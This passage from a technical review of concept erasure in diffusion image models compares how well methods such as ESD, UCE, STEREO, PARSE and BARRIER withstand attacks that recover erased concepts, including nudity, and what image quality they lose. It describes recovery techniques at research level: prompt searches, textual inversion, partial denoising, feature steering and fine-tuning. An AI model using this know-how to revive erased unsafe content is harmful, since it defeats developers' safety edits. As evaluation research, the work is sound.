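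The remaining explanations for STEREO's differing attack success rates are the strength of the search and the training of the edited model. Yin and colleagues reran STEREO's attack tests under their own set-up but took its FID and CLIP score from the original paper. If they also retrained the model, the robustness and image-quality figures in their table describe two different models. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* reports an attack success rate of only 8% for STEREO in a test that succeeded against ESD 92% of the time, so a harder search doesn't necessarily produce a high rate for STEREO. But ordinary pictures from the STEREO model in that paper were badly degraded. The published rates may therefore come from versions of STEREO that traded different amounts of image quality for robustness. Running the same search on all of these models would show whether their training explains the difference.

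Attack success rates in the same column can come from different tests. Yin and colleagues list 80.00% for ESD and 47.00% for RACE, both taken from earlier work. Neither rate can come from 142 prompts, because 80% of 142 is 113.6 and 47% is 66.74. Their rates for RECE, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and S-GRACE all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 142, so they are easier to compare. On that set, the prompt search succeeded 12.68% of the time against S-GRACE and 30.99% against STEREO, which suggests that S-GRACE is more resistant, provided that the STEREO model was a fair example of the method.

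Under CCE, the same four papers give similar rates for STEREO on nudity (4.21%, 5.43%, 5.63% and 4%), but the rates for AdvUnlearn differ more. Rival groups measured between 57.75% and 67.68%, while its developers had reported 39.44%. The gap is wider for garbage trucks, where the PARSE paper reports 91.32% and the developers reported 44%. Developers don't always report the lower rate, however. RECE's developers measured 65.49% under UnlearnDiffAtk, which is higher than the figures in the BARRIER and PARSE papers.

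The safest comparisons are between methods that one group tested on the same prompts with the same search and detector. STEREO's advantage over AdvUnlearn under CCE is also reliable, because it exceeds 50 percentage points in separate measurements by Srivatsan et al., Saha et al. and Yin et al. Individual rates for either method, and rankings that combine rates from two papers, are much less reliable.

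### What the more robust models lost

Saha and colleagues measured image quality on 5,000 COCO captions. Each cell gives FID, where lower is better, followed by the CLIP score, where higher is better:

| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.23 / 31.36 | 14.23 / 31.36 | 14.23 / 31.36 |
| ESD | 14.95 / 30.92 | 14.58 / 31.22 | 14.43 / 31.22 |
| Concept Ablation | 14.24 / 31.27 | 14.51 / 31.14 | 14.42 / 31.23 |
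| UCE | 14.55 / 31.18 | 14.56 / 31.22 | 14.58 / 31.27 |
| RACE | 20.38 / 28.62 | 15.98 / 30.56 | 17.74 / 29.60 |
| RECE | 14.91 / 30.91 | 14.32 / 31.35 | 14.88 / 31.02 |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.82 / 28.23 | 14.48 / 31.00 | 14.98 / 30.92 |
| STEREO | 16.71 / 29.87 | 16.25 / 30.65 | 16.42 / 30.61 |
| PARSE | 14.24 / 31.30 | 14.30 / 31.35 | 14.42 / 31.29 |

The paper describes this FID as a distance from the unedited model, but the unedited model itself scores 14.23, so it was probably measured against photographs.

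RACE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO generally had worse scores than the methods without gradient-based adversarial training. But a greater loss of quality doesn't predict greater robustness. RACE lost the most quality for nudity and objects and still failed against CCE. STEREO resisted both searches better than RACE for all three concepts, with a better FID for two of them.

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, published in October 2026, measures a much larger loss of image quality for STEREO. It uses CMMD, which compares two sets of pictures, as FID does, but matches human judgement better, according to the paper. After erasing nudity, the researchers compared each edited model's pictures with the original model's for the same 5,000 COCO captions. Lower CMMD is better. PPAA is the paper's own method, and DUO is a 2024 method that trains the model to remove noise less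 accurately from pictures of the target concept.

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| PPAA | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

The researchers conclude that STEREO and DUO resist recovery best but significantly degrade preservation. The table supports the first claim for both methods and the second for STEREO, whose CMMD was ten times ESD's. But DUO preserved ordinary pictures better than ESD, though less well than UCE and PPAA. The researchers report that DUO balanced erasure and preservation poorly for celebrities, styles and intellectual property, but they ran these two attack tests only on nudity.

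STEREO's CMMD is hard to reconcile with its FID, which was less than two points above ESD's in the PARSE comparison. This may be because the measures use different references, since an edited model's pictures can differ greatly from the original model's without being much further from photographs. The training also differed, as the CMMD test erased "naked person" and used "dressed person" as the anchor. It's unclear from these two results how much each difference matters.

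Robust erasure can take less computing time than AdvUnlearn. Yin and colleagues list 40 minutes for STEREO, the same as for ESD, although STEREO spends 33 of those minutes on the search.

### Damage that everyday captions hide

COCO captions describe everyday scenes, so FID and CLIP scores calculated on them can miss damage to the concepts closest to the target. If 50 of the 5,000 captions describe such concepts and an edit lowers their average CLIP score from 31 to 20, the overall score falls by only 0.11, assuming the other captions' scores stay the same. In the PARSE table, ESD's score for garbage trucks was 0.14 below the original model's, so a loss confined to a few closely related concepts could be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models.

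FID similarly dilutes the damage, and it doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. If the model draws an ordinary lorry for every caption that mentions a tow truck, the set of pictures still looks realistic. The captions rarely name a celebrity or a painter, so an edit could ruin every other painter's style and hardly affect either score.

The sample images in the PARSE paper show this kind of damage. After erasing garbage trucks, several methods could no longer generate a tow truck. After erasing nudity, most of the methods shown failed on "A photo of a person". These are selected examples, so they don't establish how common the failures are. In the broader SEE benchmark, AdvUnlearn generated little more than half of the concepts it should have preserved. Yet in the PARSE table, its FID after erasing garbage trucks was just 0.75 above the original model's.

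*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* therefore tests preservation on 50 celebrities and 50 artistic styles as well as on COCO. For example, after erasing Barack Obama, it checks pictures of Will Smith. No method could protect these test concepts during training, and if a method needed a preserve list, the researchers gave it only the anchor, such as "person". They found that existing methods could preserve general pictures and still damage these close neighbours.

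However, they had no standard set of neighbouring concepts for nudity, so they measured preservation for that concept only on COCO. They also ran UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE only on nudity, so their results don't show how much robustness degrades the concepts closest to the target.

### Whether robustness has to cost preservation

The best evidence for a trade-off comes from experiments that change one setting of a method at a time. When Yin and colleagues doubled the number of adversarial embeddings in each round of S-GRACE, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell slightly, from 12.68% to 11.97%, and FID rose from 15.01 to 15.96. They suggest that more embeddings cover more of the target concept but also distort more of what lies around it. Changing the retain weight in AdvUnlearn or the number of embeddings in STEREO's second stage produced similar trade-offs.

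Other changes improve or worsen robustness and image quality together. When Yin and colleagues had a different language model choose the keywords to preserve, the attack success rate rose to 23.94% and FID to 15.26. A poorly chosen list can therefore reduce both robustness and quality. A better method could improve both, even if every method eventually reaches a point where further robustness reduces quality.

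PPAA tries to limit the damage by stopping the edit once it has gone far enough. It fine-tunes the cross-attention key and value matrices with two main losses. With c for the target concept's embedding, c* for the anchor's, and sim for cosine similarity, they are

push = max(sim(W c, W_old c) − m, 0)

pull = max(0.4 − sim(W c, W_old c*) / sim(W_old c, W_old c*), 0)

The push loss falls to zero once the target's new output differs from its old one by a threshold set by m. The pull loss is zero as long as the new output keeps at least 40% of its original similarity to the anchor. For example, a similarity of 0.5 may fall to 0.2 without penalty. ESD's formula has no such stopping point. Other terms in PPAA's loss hold the anchor's output and the unconditional prediction in place.

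PPAA had a lower CMMD than both ESD and UCE and resisted CCE much better, so by these measures it improved both preservation and robustness. But UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against PPAA in 83% of attempts, the same rate as against SuMa and only nine percentage points lower than against ESD and UCE.

BARRIER limits damage by restricting how a layer's output may change. To erase nudity, it records the layer's inputs, called activations, while the original model processes 800 unsafe and 800 safe pictures. It finds the main directions in which the unsafe activations vary and the range that contains the middle 90% of these activations along each direction. Training may change the layer's output freely inside these ranges. In the regions on either side, a penalty limits the largest change the edit could cause.

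The program calculates this limit with interval arithmetic, which works on ranges of numbers. Suppose an edit adds 0.5z₁ − 0.2z₂ to one output, where z₁ lies between 1 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 1. The smallest change is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.0. BARRIER penalises the sum of their squares, 0.3² + 1.0² = 1.09, and no activation in the region can produce a squared change above that. This penalty covers every activation in a region, unlike UCE's preserve list, which controls individual embeddings.

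Miksa and colleagues also prove a limit on the change at any activation z, including those inside the unsafe range:

change ≤ max(|z_i| / w_i) × √(2L)

Here w_i is the width of the protected region in direction i, and L is the penalty before weighting. A small L protects other concepts but leaves less room to erase the target. If the target and other concepts occupy nearly the same range in some direction, the protected region there is thin, and a strong edit is likely to disturb both. This supports a trade-off for overlapping concepts, but it describes a single layer and gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish how much damage a given level of robustness requires.

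BARRIER cut the number of body parts detected in I2P pictures from 743 to 17, but its FID was worse, at 16.61 compared with 14.10 for the original model and 15.10 for ESD-u. Miksa and colleagues attribute the higher FID to a shift in overall appearance, and point to sample pictures in which ordinary content survived. After object erasure, a classifier no longer recognised churches at all, but still recognised chain saws in 67% of pictures. The researchers explain this difference by how much each class shares its main directions with other data.

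The PARSE paper makes the strongest case that a method can improve both robustness and image quality. After nudity erasure, PARSE's FID was 14.24, compared with 14.23 for the original model, and neither attack succeeded in more than 5.41% of attempts. PARSE ranks every token in the text encoder's vocabulary by how closely its effect on the noise prediction matches the target concept's. It then uses CLIP to check whether images generated from the highest-ranked tokens contain the target. It erases the tokens whose images do and treats the rest of the vocabulary as concepts to keep.

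Saha and colleagues tested versions of PARSE without some of these parts. For nudity, leaving out the vocabulary search raised CCE's success rate from 3.41% to 64.00% and FID from 14.24 to 15.35. Leaving out the later search for surviving embeddings raised them to 24.00% and 14.70. A better list of concepts to erase and keep would plausibly improve both measures. There is less reason to expect erasing additional embeddings to improve FID, since each one removes more from the model, so the 0.46 difference may be noise.

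The evidence on preservation is also weaker than the FID suggests. The neighbouring concepts that Saha and colleagues tested were the ones PARSE had selected for protection, about 40,000 on average. PARSE can't strictly protect them all, because their embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so 40,000 of them would normally span the whole space and leave nothing to erase. It presumably protects only the main directions.

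Saha and colleagues also combine robustness and quality into one score, BEUS. They convert the attack success rate to 1 − ASR/100 and the FID to 1/(1 + log(1 + FID)), then take the harmonic mean. BEUS is less informative than the separate figures because the logarithm makes large losses of quality look small. A model with STEREO's CCE rate of 5.43% and an FID of 50 would score 0.33, higher than AdvUnlearn's 0.29. That FID is about the same as that of the damaged model that STEREO produces in its first stage and then discards.

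PARSE prioritizes preservation over robustness in some cases. When it finds an embedding that restores the target, it erases that embedding only if more than 60% of the value vector's length remains after the protected and already erased directions are removed. An embedding that overlaps heavily with protected concepts can therefore stay in the model. CCE's low success rates suggest that such embeddings are uncommon for the three concepts tested, but CCE searches in much the same way as PARSE, so another kind of embedding search might find more.

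## Whether the concept is removed or only avoided

An attack success rate records how often a concept returns, but not why. The edited model may have kept everything it needs to draw the concept, or the test may have supplied what the model had lost. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, investigated this with tests that vary much more than the text. (They are a different group from MACE's developers.)

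### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues describe two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how a prompt steers generation, but the model can still draw the concept if something else steers it there. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers generation, but the edit lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood, which is the probability that the model draws it without a prompt.

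Bayes' rule separates the two. The probability of picture x given prompt c is

P(x|c) ∝ P(x) P(c|x)

Avoidance changes P(c|x), the model's sense of which pictures the prompt describes. Removal lowers P(x) for pictures that show the concept.

In an invented example, a model with no prompt draws churches 1% of the time, castles 1% and other things 98%. The word "church" fits a church with probability 0.9, a castle with probability 0.05 and anything else with probability 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each kind of picture, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives the first row below. The second row shows the result when the word fits every picture equally well, and the third shows the result when churches are a thousand times rarer.

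| Model, prompted for a church | Churches | Castles | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.8% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| After avoidance | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| After removal | 1.5% | 82.2% | 16.3% |

On this prompt, the two edits erase churches about equally well. If a search then finds another input that the model processes as it used to process "church", that input again produces churches 93.8% of the time after avoidance, but still only 1.5% of the time after removal. In place of churches, avoidance leaves a mixture of unrelated pictures, while removal produces mostly castles, the closest alternative that the model is still likely to generate.

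ESD is derived as a way to remove a concept, but its loss trains only the model's prediction for the concept's name. UCE changes only how the U-Net processes text. Even before any test, both methods therefore appear to avoid the concept rather than remove it.

### Edits that target the likelihood

Lu and colleagues needed some edits closer to removal for comparison, and used gradient ascent and task vectors. Gradient ascent continues ordinary diffusion training on pictures of the target concept, but with the sign of the loss reversed:

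L = −E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise that the program added. The model gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept and so becomes less likely to produce them. Since the model's prediction error has no upper limit, training has to stop before the model gets worse at everything else too. Lu and colleagues used 500 pictures per concept and stopped after 60 steps, or after ten for English springers and garbage trucks.

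A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. To erase a concept, the developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw it better, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ_erased = θ₀ − s (θ_tuned − θ₀)

Lu and colleagues chose s = 1.75, so a weight that fine-tuning raises from 0.50 to 0.52 becomes 0.50 − 1.75 × 0.02 = 0.465 in the erased model. The method assumes that if a change improves one concept, reversing it will mainly harm that concept.

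Gradient ascent isn't a pure case of removal. Lu and colleagues paired the training images with prompts, so it also changes how the model responds to those prompts. They infer unconditional likelihood from what each model fails to generate rather than measuring it directly.

### Seven edits under text-based tests

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and thirteen target concepts: the ten Imagenette classes and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Lu and colleagues generated more than 100,000 pictures in all. The percentages below exclude the three styles and give the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object. The share for the original model was about 78%.

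| Edit | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

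On ordinary prompts, all seven edits look successful. Textual inversion separates them by as much as 70 percentage points.

The three edits that best resisted textual inversion also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Part of their resistance could come from this general damage, since a model that draws most things badly will also draw a recovered concept badly. But general damage can't explain most of the gap between methods. UCE's model drew erased objects from words learned by textual inversion 95% as often as it drew unrelated objects from their ordinary names. The ratio was 45% for ESD-u, 12% for STEREO and 1% for gradient ascent.

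Textual inversion restored erased objects about twice as often with ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, as with ESD-u. The choice of layers affects how much of the concept an edit removes and which prompts it covers. Lu and colleagues trained both versions for 200 steps, while ESD's developers used 1,000, so both might have done better with more training.

### Tests that supply something other than text

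The remaining tests do not change the prompt. One masks the middle of a picture of the concept and has the edited model fill the gap. In another, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. A third adds extra noise during generation, which can lead the model towards pictures it would otherwise miss.

| Model | Masked picture | Unfinished, 5 steps | Unfinished, 10 steps | Extra noise |
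|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | – |
| UCE | 69.1% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vectors | 66.8% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model does the first ten denoising steps instead of the first five, probably because STEREO trains only against text inputs. After five steps the picture is still vague, and the edited model's response to the prompt can still turn it into something else. After ten steps more of the object is in place, and the U-Net may just finish it. Gradient ascent and task vectors make the model worse at denoising the concept itself, which would explain why their rates stay low in both cases.

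RECE shows a similar weakness. The prompt search succeeded in only 7.2% of cases, but RECE's model completed 36.5% of the partial pictures it received after five steps. RECE's extra rounds change how the U-Net processes certain embeddings, but not the layers that finish a picture. This explanation also fits the results for UCE and ESD-u. Between the fifth and tenth steps, the completion rate rises by 19 points for UCE, which leaves those layers unchanged, and by only four for ESD-u, which trains them.

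Task vectors withstood textual inversion, but the edited model still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when most of the painting was visible. The final version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* adds a test in which a small classifier recognises the concept in unfinished latents and steers generation towards it. According to Papernotes' summary of that version, this restored the concept in 30.2% of pictures from the task-vector model, 45.6% from UCE's, 5.8% from STEREO's and 3.7% from gradient ascent's. Adding noise raised the rates to 35.1%, 75.6%, 20.3% and 4.1% respectively. If these second-hand figures are right, task vectors removed much less than the textual inversion test suggested.

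Lu and colleagues also increased the strength of each edit and looked at what the model drew instead of the concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors degraded the concept gradually and tended to settle on one replacement, as the castle example predicts. ESD's pictures changed more abruptly and were more varied. A consistent replacement is an unreliable sign of removal for methods with an anchor, because an edit that maps every painter's name to "art" would also produce one without making the original style any less likely.

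### Where a recovered concept comes from

Each of these tests supplies some information of its own, so a test may bring back a concept that the model did not keep. Concluding that the model kept the concept therefore requires comparing the result with what the same test would produce on a model that lacked it.

People use textual inversion to teach a model subjects it has never seen, so Papernotes lists among the study's limitations that a recovered concept may come from the optimisation itself. But the learned word's 768 numbers are far too few to hold the details of many different churches, so the U-Net has to provide them. It might do so by combining features it kept for other reasons, such as stone walls, towers and pointed windows. A model that does this can still draw churches, which is what matters to someone worried about its output, even if it hasn't kept a separate representation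 of them.

The result for gradient ascent partly answers the objection. Textual inversion restored the object in only 0.6% of pictures, so it can't teach every object to every model. However, this model draws barely half of the unrelated objects, so it may be bad at learning anything. Running the same search on it for an object that was never erased would settle this, but the published table of search results covers only erased concepts. A model trained from the start without the concept would be an even better comparison. Retraining Stable Diffusion this way would be very expensive, but two small models, one trained with churches and one without, would be enough.

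A starting latent has 16,384 numbers, so it can carry much more information than a word. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) describes a search for starting noise that makes an edited model reproduce a given picture of the erased concept. The search succeeded across nine erasure methods and six concepts, and several different starting points could produce the same picture. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which tests erasure with more than text, reports reproduction rates above 90% from such latents with an empty prompt, when the tester has access to the weights.

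Rusanovsky takes this as evidence that information about the concept persists in the model. The recovered noise supports this interpretation because it had a high likelihood, meaning that it resembled the random noise from which generation normally starts. But people use the same technique to reconstruct and edit their own photographs, which the model has never seen. Without added randomness, sampling is a nearly reversible calculation, so a great many pictures have a starting point that leads to them. Reproducing a church is evidence that the model retains the concept only if pictures of churches are easier to reproduce, or have more probable starting points, than pictures of things the model never learned.

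The test with unfinished pictures has a milder form of the same problem, because the original model has already drawn part of the object. The low rates for gradient ascent show that ten steps by the original model are not enough unless the second model can continue the picture. They don't show how much of the 62.1% for UCE came from the edited model and how much from the picture it received. It would help to have the edited models finish the same pictures with an empty prompt, and to give the damaged models unfinished pictures of unrelated objects.

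The masked pictures are the weakest evidence. The mask covered only about a fifth of each picture, and the classifier was given the whole picture, so it could often recognise the object from the part no model had changed. As a result, all seven edits scored between 61.7% and 69.1%. A grey square in place of the mask would have shown how much the visible part contributes to the score. CLIP scores for the masked area alone avoid this problem, but they rank the edits differently. Gradient ascent's filled-in areas matched the concept better than ESD-u's (24.8 against 23.9), although gradient ascent resisted textual inversion far better.

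Extra noise can't teach the model the concept, because it carries no information about it. But the test also makes many attempts, generating 24 pictures for each prompt and keeping the one that CLIP rates as closest to the concept. If each attempt had succeeded independently at ESD-u's ordinary rate of 1.0%, at least one would have succeeded for 21% of prompts, not far below the 27.7% that Lu and colleagues measured. The same calculation for UCE gives 66%, three times the measured 21.9%. Real attempts are not independent, because successes cluster in particular concepts, but the test's results should still be compared with the best of 24 ordinary pictures.

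### Evidence from inside the network

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to restore erased concepts by changing the U-Net's activations. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They trained the autoencoders only on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so that erasure couldn't influence which features the autoencoders learned.

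Shi and colleagues then gave both the original and the edited model pairs of prompts that described the same scene and differed only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. The difference between a feature's responses to the two prompts measures how closely it tracks cats. They selected the 30 features whose response to the target had weakened most after erasure. During generation, they added the original model's response on those features to the edited model's activations. They left the weights and prompts unchanged and used the same addition for every scene, including scenes they had not used to construct it.

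The study covered thirteen concepts and six methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and two newer ones, SPEED and SDErasure, which also change only cross-attention. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable test cases. A case was usable if the original model generated the target and the edited model didn't. About a fifth of the candidate cases were unusable because the edited model still generated the target from an ordinary prompt.

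A combination counted as recovered if the selected features restored the target in at least 20 percentage points more pictures than random features did, with a statistically significant difference. By this standard, 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity recovered, but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos. These are some of the rates:

| Target concept | Original | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
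|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Truck | 100% | 96% | 79% | 62% | 34% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Nudity | 91% | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 12% | 0% | 15% | – |
| Pikachu | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |

Random features restored these targets in at most 8% of pictures. With the layer-selection rule that worked better overall, features from a different concept succeeded in 4% of cases on average, compared with 40% for the right concept's features. These controls show that not every disturbance of the activations brings the concept back. Lu and colleagues' extra-noise test also averaged 4% in this study, with one attempt per case instead of 24, which strengthens the suspicion that its earlier success was due in large part to repeated attempts.

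The rates in the table are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing layers and the table shows whichever did better on the test scenes for each combination. They describe these results as exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new pictures for cats and UCE, the detector found cats in 7 of 48, or 15%, instead of 76%. It found none with random features. The difference is real but below the 20 points the study required. The detector can also respond to fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. In a separate sample of pictures from the same edit, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures with the selected features and in 1 of 20 with random ones.

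The audit also doesn't settle how much information the edited model retained, as Shi and colleagues say. The added direction comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the edited model may be drawing a cat from information that the test supplied. But the addition is identical at every position in the picture and at every step, so it can't specify where the ears or legs go. The edited U-Net has to produce the shape itself, which suggests that the layers after the intervention still hold a good deal of information about cats. This is to be expected after a cross-attention edit, which leaves almost all of those layers' weights unchanged.

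It is also uncertain whether the weakened features explain the erasure. An edited model that isn't drawing a cat will have weaker cat features for that reason alone. Shi and colleagues checked this for cats and UCE by giving the original and edited models the same unfinished picture, and the edited model still responded less to cats. But the features selected by this comparison overlapped only about 15% with the original selection. In another comparison, features chosen for their importance to the concept, regardless of whether erasure had weakened them, restored cats in 21 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 for the weakened features.

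The low rates for styles don't show that the styles were removed. A simpler intervention brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner by adding the whole average difference between the two prompts' activations instead of a few features. Styles may be spread over so many features that 30 are too few to restore them.

### Return after further training

Someone with the weights can also train an erased model further. In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), Liu and Zhang tested whether small changes to the weights restore concepts erased by ESD, UCE, MACE, Forget-Me-Not, AGE and ConceptPrune. In one test they moved the weights in the opposite direction to the erasure, and in the other they fine-tuned the edited model on a few pictures of the concept. They report that minor updates could often restore the erased concepts. *M-ErasureBench* cites work by George and colleagues (2025) that also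 revived erased concepts by fine-tuning on a few samples.

The result with a few pictures is open to the same objection as textual inversion. Developers designed this kind of fine-tuning to teach new subjects, so it may have taught the model the concept again. The speed of relearning would be better evidence than success alone. If an erased model relearns churches from fewer pictures, or in fewer steps, than it needs to learn an equally complicated object it has never seen, it has probably retained part of the concept. Pushing the weights back requires no pictures of the concept, but it uses information about how the erasure worked.

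*Erased or Dormant?* also derives limits on how far an edited model departs from the original. In principle a small edit is easy to reverse, since moving the weights back by the same amount restores the original exactly. But people who have only the edited weights may not know how to move them back, so the experiments are better evidence than the limits of whether they could reverse the edit.

Both of Liu and Zhang's tests target the erased concept, so they don't show whether it would return if someone fine-tuned the model for an unrelated purpose, such as learning a company's products or a new drawing style. That could be the more serious failure for a developer, because the concept would return without anyone trying to recover it.

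### Nearer avoidance or nearer removal

UCE and ESD-x are the clearest cases of avoidance. Supplying learned words, unfinished pictures or internal features each brought their target objects back at high rates, and these inputs differ so much that no single objection applies to all three tests. RECE is a similar case, although it resists prompt searches. AdvUnlearn, which wasn't among the seven edits, necessarily avoids the concept rather than removing it, because it edits only the text encoder.

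Gradient ascent is the method most likely to have removed the concept, followed by STEREO. The case for STEREO is weaker because a more complete image from the original model undid part of its effect. Task vectors are harder to place because they resisted learned words as well as STEREO did, but apparently did not resist classifier guidance.

ESD-u falls between the groups, and its position seems to depend on the concept. In the sparse-autoencoder audit, cats returned in 10% of pictures, fire hydrants in 18%, trucks in 79% and bicycles in all of them. A method may remove one object and only avoid another, perhaps because some objects share more of their parts with things the model still draws.

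NYU DICE Lab's *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, an earlier project page for the study, described many methods as falling into the two categories. On the later page, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. That is a fair reading of the results for UCE, ESD and RECE, but a single edit can do both, weakening the link to the prompt and making the concept less likely, as ESD-u probably does.

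Removal is also hard to distinguish from general damage. In the castle example, removal affected only churches, but gradient ascent and STEREO cut recognition of unrelated concepts to little more than half, so their models may have lost the target through a wider decline. A more direct test would measure how well each edited model denoises real pictures of the target with an empty prompt, compared with pictures of similar objects. If the concept has truly been removed, the denoising error should rise sharply for the target but hardly at all for similar objects.

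## Whether the comparison holds for newer image models

Most of the comparisons so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022. Later models have different text encoders, a different denoising network and a different training objective, and each change affects some erasure methods more than others.

SDXL still has a U-Net with cross-attention, but it combines the embeddings of two text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes patches of the latent as tokens alongside the text tokens. They also add T5, a language model, to the CLIP encoders. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that a U-Net receives the same text embeddings throughout generation, whereas these transformers update them in every layer.

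### The negative-prompt loss in velocities

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching. During training, a program mixes pure noise ε with a finished latent x₁ along a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t) ε + t x₁

Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. The model learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − ε, and generation follows the predicted velocity from noise to picture in small steps. Since v = (x_t − ε) / t, every velocity prediction corresponds to exactly one noise prediction, and ESD's loss can be rewritten with velocities in place of noise:

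L = ‖v_θ(x_t, c) − (v*(x_t) − η [v*(x_t, c) − v*(x_t)])‖²

The two targets are equivalent because ESD weights the unconditional and conditional predictions by 1 + η and −η, which add up to one. In the earlier example, the unconditional noise prediction was (0.2, 0.1), the prediction for the concept's name was (0.5, −0.1), and ESD's target at η = 1 was (−0.1, 0.3). If x_t is (0.8, 0.4) and t is 0.5, the two predictions become velocities of (1.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.0). The new target is (1.8, 0.2), which is the velocity for a noise prediction of (−0.1, 0.3). The losses differ only in how they weight errors, because the squared error in velocities is the squared error in noise divided by t², so errors in noisier latents count for more.

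Kumar and colleagues left ESD out of their study, partly because they consider it tied to U-Net models. Its formula doesn't require a U-Net, and other researchers have run ESD on FLUX, where it erased much less than on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### ESD on FLUX

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares ESD with three methods designed for flow matching, all on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX that needs few sampling steps. EraseAnything fine-tunes small adapters, and DVE corrects the velocity during generation. FlowErase-RL, the paper's own method, uses reinforcement learning. It generates a group of pictures from a prompt, scores each one, and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. For nudity, the score combines a detector's output with the picture's CLIP similarity to a version of the prompt without nudity. On unrelated prompts, a picture scores higher for matching the prompt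 and staying close to a reference picture.

The object columns below give accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's, averaged over the ten Imagenette classes:

| Model | Exposed body parts detected (I2P) | FID after nudity erasure | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 602 | 21.98 | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 419 | 21.60 | 54.78% | 55.42% |
| EraseAnything | 360 | 23.23 | 78.98% | 71.67% |
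| DVE | 201 | 23.89 | 3.82% | 19.43% |
| FlowErase-RL | 53 | 21.27 | 0.77% | 98.1% |

ESD removed 30% of the detected nudity, compared with 83% in its developers' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It did even worse on objects. Recognition of the erased class fell less than one percentage point more than recognition of the other nine, so the edit damaged other objects almost as much as its target. EraseAnything preserved the erased objects slightly better than the objects it was meant to keep. These results suggest that the baselines' settings didn't suit this model, so the size of FlowErase-RL's lead is uncertain.

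Low guidance strength may be part of the problem. The experiments used a strength of 1, which doesn't magnify the reversal that ESD trains into the model, whereas a strength of 7.5 on Stable Diffusion does. *FlowErase-RL* doesn't include a test at other strengths to check this explanation.

FlowErase-RL performed very differently on the older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It cut detections from 743 to 29, but FID rose from 34.86 to 56.38 and the CLIP score fell from 33.11 to 28.35. On FLUX both scores improved slightly, though the CLIP gain is weak evidence of preservation because the training rewards CLIP similarity.

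In *FlowErase-OPD*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) erased twelve concepts together from the same FLUX model. They measured the share of detected nudity that remained, averaged over I2P and six sets of adversarial prompts. ESD left 50.80% when it erased nudity alone and 77.94% when it erased all twelve concepts. Kim and colleagues likewise found on Stable Diffusion that ESD weakens when it has to move away from many concepts at once. FlowErase-RL also did worse with twelve concepts, leaving 23.80% instead of 8.73%, and its FID rose to 64.74. Sun and colleagues' own method trains one model to imitate twelve separately edited models, and to imitate the original model on ordinary captions. It left 6.08%, with an FID of 21.11.

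### The same methods on three newer models

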